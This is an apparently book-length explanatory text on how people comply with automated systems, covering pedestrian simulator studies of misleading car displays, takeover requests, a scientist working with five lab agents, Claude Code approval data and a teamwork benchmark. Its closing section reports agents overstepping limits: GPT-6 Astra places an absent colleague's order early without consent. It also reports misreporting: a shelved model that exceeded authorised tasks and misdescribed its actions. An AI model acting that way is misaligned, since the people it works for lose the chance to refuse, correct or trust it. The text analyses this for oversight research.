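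Several earlier studies suggest that pedestrians judge a car mainly by its speed and distance, in which case a wrong display of its intent would do little harm. Faas, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Pedestrians' Trust in Automated Vehicles*, ask whether displaying a car's intent helps people to trust it appropriately and cross safely. Making the display contradict the car's movement is the most direct way to find out which cue people follow.

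### When the light came on and the car drove on

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) tested 60 people in a room-sized simulator at the University of Leeds. Participants wore tracking glasses and could walk freely across a virtual one-lane road. On each of 50 trials, a car came round a blind corner at 30 mph. The researchers told participants beforehand that a pulsing band of white light on the car meant it was yielding.

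In each block of 12 trials, the light came on six times, and the car stopped each time. In the other six trials the light stayed off, and the car stopped twice and drove past four times. Over the first three blocks, the car therefore stopped in all 18 trials with the light on and in 6 of the 18 with it off.

On trial 37, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going at full speed and reached the participant less than three seconds later. Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 (36 per cent) were on the road as it passed. Some had walked more than a metre out, and the car hit them. The light failed again on trial 50, after another block of 12 correct trials.

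| People on the road as the car passed | Light usually came on 1 s before braking | Light usually came on 1 s after braking began |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | 10 of 28 | 9 of 25 |
| Second failure | 0 of 28 | 5 of 25 |

The experiment also has a good baseline. In the 12 earlier trials in which the car drove past with the light off, only four people were ever on the road as it passed. The car drove at the same speed in those trials as in the failure, so the light must explain most of the difference. The count may be too low, because some people started to cross but stepped back when they saw the car wasn't slowing.

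The researchers excluded seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't yielding. This made the baseline look better, because these people were the least attentive to the car. But the results were generally the same with all 60 participants included.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues expected people who were used to an early light to be more easily misled. The groups did not differ at the first failure, and the early-light group did better at the second. The researchers suggest that an early light leaves time to check whether the car is slowing, and that people learned to use this time after the first failure. A late light leaves less time to learn that habit. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and it rests on five people.

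### An experiment in which nobody stepped out

Holländer and colleagues had run a smaller experiment with 18 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. The car's display was meant to show a green person if the car was going to stop and a yellow hand if it wasn't. Nine participants saw only correct displays in their 12 trials. The other nine saw one incorrect display, on the ninth trial. For about half of them, the car showed the green person but drove on, and for the rest it showed the yellow hand but stopped.

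Everyone followed the display on the 207 trials where it was correct, and everyone waited on the nine where it was wrong. People who were wrongly shown a green person ignored it, probably because they could see the car still coming. Those wrongly shown a yellow hand obeyed it even though the car was stationary, and told the experimenter that they had waited because of the hand.

Only four or five people in this experiment saw a false signal to cross, too few to show that they were much more careful than those in Leeds. If each had a 36 per cent chance of stepping out, as in Leeds, the chance that nobody did would be between one in nine and one in six (0.64⁵ ≈ 0.11 and 0.64⁴ ≈ 0.17). They had also seen only about four correct green signals before the false one, compared with 18 correct lights in Leeds, so they had had less time to stop checking.

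Mistakenly showing the yellow hand is the less dangerous error, because the pedestrian loses only a few seconds. It is also easy to overlook, because accident figures don't include needless waiting. A city full of displays that wrongly told people to wait would have a good safety record, even though many pedestrians would be annoyed.

### Crossing recovered faster than trust

After the first failure in Leeds, people went back to crossing when the light came on, but both groups entered the road later than before. This suggests that some of them were now waiting to see the car slow down, a move from blind to verified compliance in Schuler and Yang's terms. A count of successful crossings would not show this change, because people who check first still cross.

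Trust fell to about 2 out of 10 on the failure trials and then largely recovered. In the block after the first failure, the early-light group still trusted the car less than before, while the late-light group's drop was not quite significant (p = 0.057). Trust recovered even faster in Holländer and colleagues' study, where ratings were back up on the next trial. When asked at the end whether the car had behaved as expected, seven of the nine participants who had encountered the error said yes. They may have judged the car fairly, since 11 of the 12 trials were good, or they may not have attributed the error to the car.

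In the video experiment, trust also fell sharply after the car failed to yield. People soon went back to crossing as before, but their trust took longer to recover. Anyone judging trust by crossing behaviour would therefore have concluded too early that it had recovered.

Quick recovery can be reasonable, because pedestrians can learn from earlier failures to check, which takes only a second or two. Crossing without checking is much harder to justify. If it saves one second and being hit is as bad as losing 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), the rule for following advice requires the display to be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The Leeds light was right 24 times out of 26, or 92 per cent.

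Participants also couldn't have learned from experience that the light was reliable enough to trust. A light that was wrong 15 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of being right 18 times in a row. They had a better reason to trust it, which was that the researchers had told them what it meant. They also knew that a virtual car couldn't injure them, so a wrong signal could at worst frighten them. Their behaviour may have been quite reasonable in a simulator, but it could be fatal on a real road.

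### The person inside the car

A different kind of compliance experiment involves people inside automated cars. A conditionally automated car drives itself most of the time but signals the driver to take over in situations it can't handle, such as thick fog. Compliance means taking the controls when signaled.

Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, had 30 people ride in a simulated car of this kind, with a small humanoid robot making the requests. The robot's information about the road was all accurate for half the participants, while a third of it was wrong for the other half. On the first drive, the robot gave its reasons with each request, but on the second it gave them only if the driver asked.

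When the robot gave reasons on demand, drivers with the inaccurate robot complied less often than those with the accurate one (p = 0.035). When it gave them immediately, compliance did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.63). Taylor and colleagues think the explanations led drivers to trust the inaccurate robot too much.

That conclusion rests on only 9 refusals out of 240 requests, and how they were divided has to be inferred from the published test statistics. With reasons given at once, two drivers in one group and three in the other refused once each. With reasons on demand, four drivers with the inaccurate robot refused once each, and nobody with the accurate robot did. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.10 for four out of 15 against none out of 15. The drives also came in a fixed order, so practice could explain the change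 between them.

Response times are better evidence that accuracy mattered. Drivers took over after 2.45 seconds on average with the inaccurate robot and 1.54 seconds with the accurate one (p = 0.037). Taylor and colleagues suggest that drivers who had heard false information checked the road before acting. As in Leeds, people seem to have responded to an unreliable machine more by complying slowly than by refusing.

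This experiment used "reliability" in an unusual sense, to mean the accuracy of what the robot said about the road. A driver could have good reason to take over even if the robot described the hazard wrongly. Refusing was also harmless, because the researchers had told participants that they didn't have to comply, and the car avoided the obstacle by itself if they didn't.

In *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested a milder request, only to watch the road. They filmed people playing a tablet game in a driving simulator, where the car made this request before each of five zebra crossings. Pedestrians stepped out at only two of the crossings. Everyone looked up every time. But among people who had not had to take over after either of the first two requests, three of six got their hands ready at the third,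 and none of four got a foot ready. Among those who had had to take over both times, all three got their hands ready and all four got a foot ready.

These groups are tiny, but the effect is in the same direction as in the alarm experiments, where false alarms reduced compliance. The study also shows how much a compliance rate depends on what the researcher counts. Drivers always responded with a glance to a request that was needed two times in five, but some had stopped responding with their feet after two needless requests. Pedestrians can also comply to different degrees, from looking at the display to leaning forward to stepping out.

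Takeover requests rank lower on the ten-level scale than a driverless car does for a pedestrian. While the car drives itself, it acts without approval, but the driver can override it by braking, so it is at about level 7. When it issues a takeover request, it is an alarm aid, since it signals a problem and leaves the response to the driver. Once she complies, she is driving at level 1. A pedestrian in front of the car cannot operate its brakes. The same car can therefore be at level 7 for one person and close to level 10 for another, as the mislabelled map was in the four-drone experiment.

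### From simulators to robotaxis

Robotaxis now carry passengers without a driver on public streets in several cities. Evidence of how pedestrians there respond to misleading signals is hard to find, so it is uncertain how closely their behaviour matches that seen in simulators. *Go Ahead, Please!* (2022), from the Technical University of Munich, does, however, describe a controlled test of pedestrians' reactions to external displays at a real crossing.

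One obstacle is that a good display would rarely fail. If it were wrong once in 10,000 signals, observers would have to watch about 10,000 signalled encounters, on average, to see one failure. At the Leeds rate of 36 per cent, they would need nearly 28,000 to see one person step out after a false signal. Researchers could not ethically speed this up by making real cars give false signals to passers-by.

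The simulator studies may overestimate or underestimate how often a wrong signal would mislead pedestrians on real streets. Participants in Leeds knew what the light meant, and the researchers had made it brighter after people in pilot tests sometimes overlooked a fainter one. Pedestrians who have had no instruction might not notice the light on a real car, in which case it wouldn't mislead them. But participants also had only one car to watch and nothing else to do. A person on a busy street may be looking at her phone, and after thousands of correct signals she may check the car even less than someone who has seen 18.

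Misdirected signals would be easier to study on real streets than faulty ones. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car may light up because it is stopping for someone further down the road, and a nearer pedestrian may assume the signal is for her. This requires no equipment failure, so it should be much more common than a false display. Cameras at a crossing could record how long the nearer pedestrian waited after the display lit up before stepping out, and whether the car had begun to slow by then. Pedestrians who met the same model of car with its display off would be the baseline.

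### How close this comes to the missing case

The simulated cars stopped or kept going without human input, and in the Leeds failures nothing the pedestrian did affected them, which is level 10 in the strict sense. Pedestrians have some influence over real cars. Kaleefathullah and colleagues discuss Millard-Ball's (2018) argument that driverless cars will be so cautious that pedestrians can step out carelessly and expect them to stop. A pedestrian who can stop a car by walking in front of it has a kind of veto, but she risks her life to use it because she can't be sure the car will stop.

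The displays were sometimes wrong, but each person saw only one or two errors. That is enough to show that a single failure makes people more careful, but not how they would respond to a display that was wrong on one crossing in five for months. The measurement of compliance is the strongest part of these experiments, because the researchers recorded people's physical movements and, in Leeds, had a baseline without the signal.

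A pedestrian and a driverless car both need to avoid a collision, but otherwise they are competitors for the same stretch of road rather than teammates, and neither needs the other to get where it is going. A pedestrian who distrusts the car can usually let it pass and lose a few seconds, whereas a photographer who waits for the drone to go away loses the picture. A closer comparison to the drone crew would be a loading yard where a worker has to step behind a driverless lorry to load it, and a lamp shows when it has stopped. She can't avoid the lorry without leaving the job undone.

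## Language-model agents that run the work

The driverless cars acted without approval but did not work with the pedestrians. The synthetic pilot worked with people, but it handled ordinary English so poorly that they had to learn how to write to it. Agents based on language models have much less trouble with language. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages to other agents. Such an agent can plan a job, do part of it and assign the rest.

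Experimenters therefore no longer need a script or a hidden person to produce a teammate that acts without approval, which largely removes one of the old reasons for avoiding the top levels of autonomy. Changing the level can be as simple as changing the setting that makes the agent ask first. But experimenters lose control over the errors, because a language-model agent, unlike the hidden person who played the synthetic pilot, makes its own mistakes and may make different ones each time. They have to work out afterwards what went wrong and who noticed.

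### One scientist and five agents

Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, did this for a team at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The team used a powerful X-ray source to map how tiny rods and other particles had packed together in different parts of a thin film. Each measurement covered one small spot, so the team had to keep deciding where to measure next.

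| Member | Job |
|---|---|
| Scientist | Sets the goals, judges the results and approves changes |
| Lead agent | Turns the goals into tasks and assigns them |
| Operator agent | Runs the instrument |
| Analyst agent | Turns X-ray images into numbers |
| Planning agent | Sets up the statistical model that picks the next spot |
| Writer agent | Produces live plots and reports |

Once the agents had set up the measuring loop, it ran without needing approval for each step. One program picked a position, another moved the sample and took an image, and a third analysed the image so that the first could pick again. While the loop ran, the scientist could write to the lead agent or any of the others. The team worked for more than 50 hours in three sessions held weeks apart.

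Luthra and colleagues kept all the messages and had another language model list the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections in them. For each correction, the model looked for who had introduced the error and who had first caught it.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All corrections** | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Scientist introduced the error | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Lead agent introduced it | 53 | 73 | 64 |
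| Another agent introduced it | 24 | 64 | 57 |
| Source not found | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| Scientist caught the error | 17 | 14 | 26 |
| Lead agent caught it | 41 | 66 | 69 |
| Another agent caught it | 29 | 82 | 48 |

The lead agent introduced more errors than any other participant, but it caught many of its own (25, 26 and 37 in the three sessions). The agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors, which were mostly slips and poor estimates, such as naming the wrong data folder or giving a value off by a factor of ten.

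The scientist caught 55 errors that came from the agents or had no clear source, often by looking at the plots. In the third session, the lead agent confirmed that the smallest step between measurements was set to 0.01 millimetres but didn't check whether the setting had any effect. The scientist noticed on a plot that the positions still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid, and the planning agent then corrected the code.

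In the second session, the scientist caught fewer errors than in the first, while the team corrected nearly twice as many. Luthra and colleagues suggest this happened because the lead agent could keep less text in view during that session and the other agents corrected many of its statements about their own programs. But the scientist might also have caught fewer errors after coming to rely on the agents to check one another, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

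The counts can't be used to calculate the agents' reliability either, because they leave out errors that nobody caught. They also depend on how much each member did. The four specialist agents introduced 22 errors per 100 messages, compared with 6 for the lead agent and 3 for the scientist. But the scientist wrote less than 1 per cent of the text and introduced by far the most errors relative to the amount written. Between a third and two-fifths of the corrections only cleared up a mistaken statement and required no repair.

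### Who followed whom

The scientist could overrule the agents at several points. The scientist requested 23 changes to the measuring loop, such as a new goal or search area, and approved each one before it took effect. The operator agent even asked permission to slightly alter a sample's name. The scientist could also interrupt the motors by hand or close the program that connected the agents to the instrument. The team was therefore at about level 5 for changes to the loop and about level 7, with an override, for single measurements.

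It is much less clear how often the scientist did what the lead agent asked. Luthra and colleagues report that between 41 and 56 per cent of the scientist's decisions took up one of the lead agent's ideas, but this isn't a compliance rate because they also count refusals and postponements as decisions. They report that the team eventually adopted about 65 per cent of the lead agent's ideas, but this includes ideas the lead agent approved itself.

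The lead agent also sent about 100 messages that were mainly questions. Some must have gone to other agents, and Luthra and colleagues don't report how many the scientist answered. The same figure was missing from the synthetic pilot experiments, but in both cases the researchers have the messages they need to calculate it. They could also mark each proposal to the scientist as sound or unsound in hindsight, then compare how often the scientist accepted each kind.

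The study contains better evidence that the agents complied with the scientist than that the scientist complied with them. The agents edited code to carry out 226 of the scientist's 557 decisions, and typically made the first edit within three or four minutes.

Luthra and colleagues caution that their findings come from one scientist, one instrument and one agent platform. Setting up the measurements took about two hours with the agents, compared with roughly six for a basic experiment at the same instrument in the past, but the study had no control group that did the same work without agents or with deliberately less reliable ones. The scientist caught more errors in the third session than in the second, but by then the scientist had more practice, the task was harder and the lead agent could process more text at once.

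The classification of messages adds some uncertainty. An Anthropic model classified them, and the agents also ran on Anthropic models. Two OpenAI models upheld 84 and 79 per cent of the corrections when they checked the whole chain of events. A human reader upheld 18 of 21 corrections but only 8 of 13 decisions, so the table of errors is probably more reliable than the figures on who decided what.

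### An experiment with three levels

*The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance* (Qasemzadeh, 2026), a master's student project, compared three versions of a mock website for exam registration. The analysis covers the 160 participants who started the task, divided at random between the versions. In the manual version, participants chose the exams and the site only checked that the choice was valid. In the assistance version, the site suggested a set of exams that they could edit. In the execution version, the site chose the set, and they could accept it, skip it or ask for another.

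| | Manual | Assistance | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to finish | 27 s | 18 s | 11 s |
| Gave up before finishing | 45% | 33% | 17% |
| Intervened at least once | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Median number of interventions | 7 | 3 | 3 |

People finished faster as the site did more, and fewer gave up. Nine out of ten people intervened in the execution version, but probably not because they objected to it. At least the middle half of that group made exactly three interventions each. Such a uniform number looks like a routine part of using the page, and the software did record choosing a semester from a menu as an edit.

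Turning down a proposal is a clearer sign of disagreement. In the execution version, 23 per cent of people skipped a proposal or asked for another, while 35 per cent rejected one in the assistance version. Qasemzadeh did not test this difference separately. The site was also equally reliable throughout, so the experiment can't show whether people would have rejected more proposals from a site that made more mistakes.

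Despite its name, the execution version was at about level 5, because people still had to accept the site's choice. "Delegation" can mislead in the same way. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people "delegated" by accepting a simulated AI's answer instead of acting on their own, so the AI only advised them.

### How often people approve and interrupt

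Many people now choose an agent's level of autonomy. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default for approval before each action, which is level 5. Turning on automatic approval moves it to about level 7, because it then acts by itself but the user can still interrupt it.

Anthropic analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of the agent's turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

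Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before the agent takes it, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A user complies each time she approves a request, but once she turns on automatic approval, researchers can measure only her reliance.

Experience may not be the whole cause. These figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent would probably have stopped long before that. Experienced users may also take on harder work, and people interrupt more often when the work is complex.

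Many interruptions also weren't rejections. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 of them. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had already got enough help. Counting every interruption as a refusal would therefore exaggerate how often people disagreed with the agent.

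*The human in the loop illusion*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, gives a 93 per cent approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests. Like the overall agreement rate in the hostile-ship experiment, that figure doesn't show whether people refused the bad requests or approved them.

Interventions can also become rarer because the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct, because they checked less carefully, or both.

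Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them. The other 27 per cent may include actions by agents that work without human approval, but Anthropic can't see whether someone reviews their work later. Claude made these classifications too. Even if they are correct, they describe how closely people supervise an agent, not what a customer does when the agent sends her a wrong instruction that she can't cancel.

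### When the human teammate is simulated

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested how well 18 language models worked with others in small simulated teams. The 240 tasks cover eight aspects of teamwork, such as refusing an unsafe shortcut, drawing out information a colleague holds, and checking work another model left behind.

Wu and colleagues had each model do each task alone, then in a team where nothing went wrong, and then in a team where one colleague caused trouble. They scored a model only on tasks it could do alone, so that a low score would reflect poor teamwork rather than inability. The best score was 82.2 out of 100. Five leading models passed at least 93 per cent of the tests in which a colleague pressed them to do something unsafe. But when a colleague pushed for a worse deal and threatened to walk away,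 the models reached the best joint deal only 14 per cent of the time.

These results measure an agent's compliance with a colleague. They can't measure the colleague's compliance with the agent, because the troublesome colleague is a script. After each message from the agent, other language models label it from a short list that includes "complies" and "challenges", and the label determines the colleague's next line. If a scripted doctor backs down in 60 out of 100 runs, that is because the agent's messages received the required label in those 60 runs, not because a doctor decided to back down.

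A language model playing the doctor would give more varied replies than the script, but researchers would still need to study real doctors to find out whether they behave that way. Whether a real doctor complies might also depend on tiredness, the risk of losing a patient or having to face a colleague the next day, none of which applies to a simulated doctor.

Wu and colleagues compared the models with people in earlier studies of similar situations. They did not give the test to people, partly because anyone who knows that a conflict is only a test also knows how to score well. In one of the earlier studies, researchers asked 1,013 nurses and doctors what they would do if a doctor pressed for a lumbar puncture without a recent platelet count, and 79 per cent said they would speak up. That is a stated intention, and fewer might speak up on a busy ward. The doctor in the question was also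 a person, so even the respondents' behaviour on a ward wouldn't show how they respond to an agent.

Wu and colleagues compared models with people's actual behaviour, using 13 tasks based on recorded negotiations. Only one of the 13 pairs of people had found the best joint deal, while the leading models found it in 24 per cent of runs. But the people had been bargaining for their own points, whereas the models' goal was the best deal for both sides. The people were also negotiating with each other, not with an agent.

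### Acting beyond the task

Some of the tests reward a model for acting without being asked. In one, the model places orders for a university purchasing team, and a supplier announces that prices will rise by 9 per cent on Monday. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found that a colleague on leave had an approved order for £18,640 planned for Monday. It placed the order early and saved the team £1,677.

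Wu and colleagues count this as good teamwork, and the colleague would probably agree. But the colleague had approved the order for Monday, had no say in the change and was not there to stop it. From the colleague's point of view, the agent was at level 10 for that one action. If the price had fallen on Monday instead, the colleague would have discovered the agent's error only after it had happened.

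Developers already have to deal with agents that do more than their instructions allow. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI dropped the model's planned October release after internal tests. In those tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

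An agent that acts outside its task or misreports its actions can change level without anyone changing a setting. An agent that should ask before acting is at level 5 only while it asks. If it acts outside its task, the user has no chance to refuse, as when Kroon's rescue robot took the helper. If it also misreports the action, she may still be able to override it but not know there is anything to undo. A researcher who counted only the requests the user approved would record her as fully in control, so a study of compliance with such agents needs a separate record of what the agent did.
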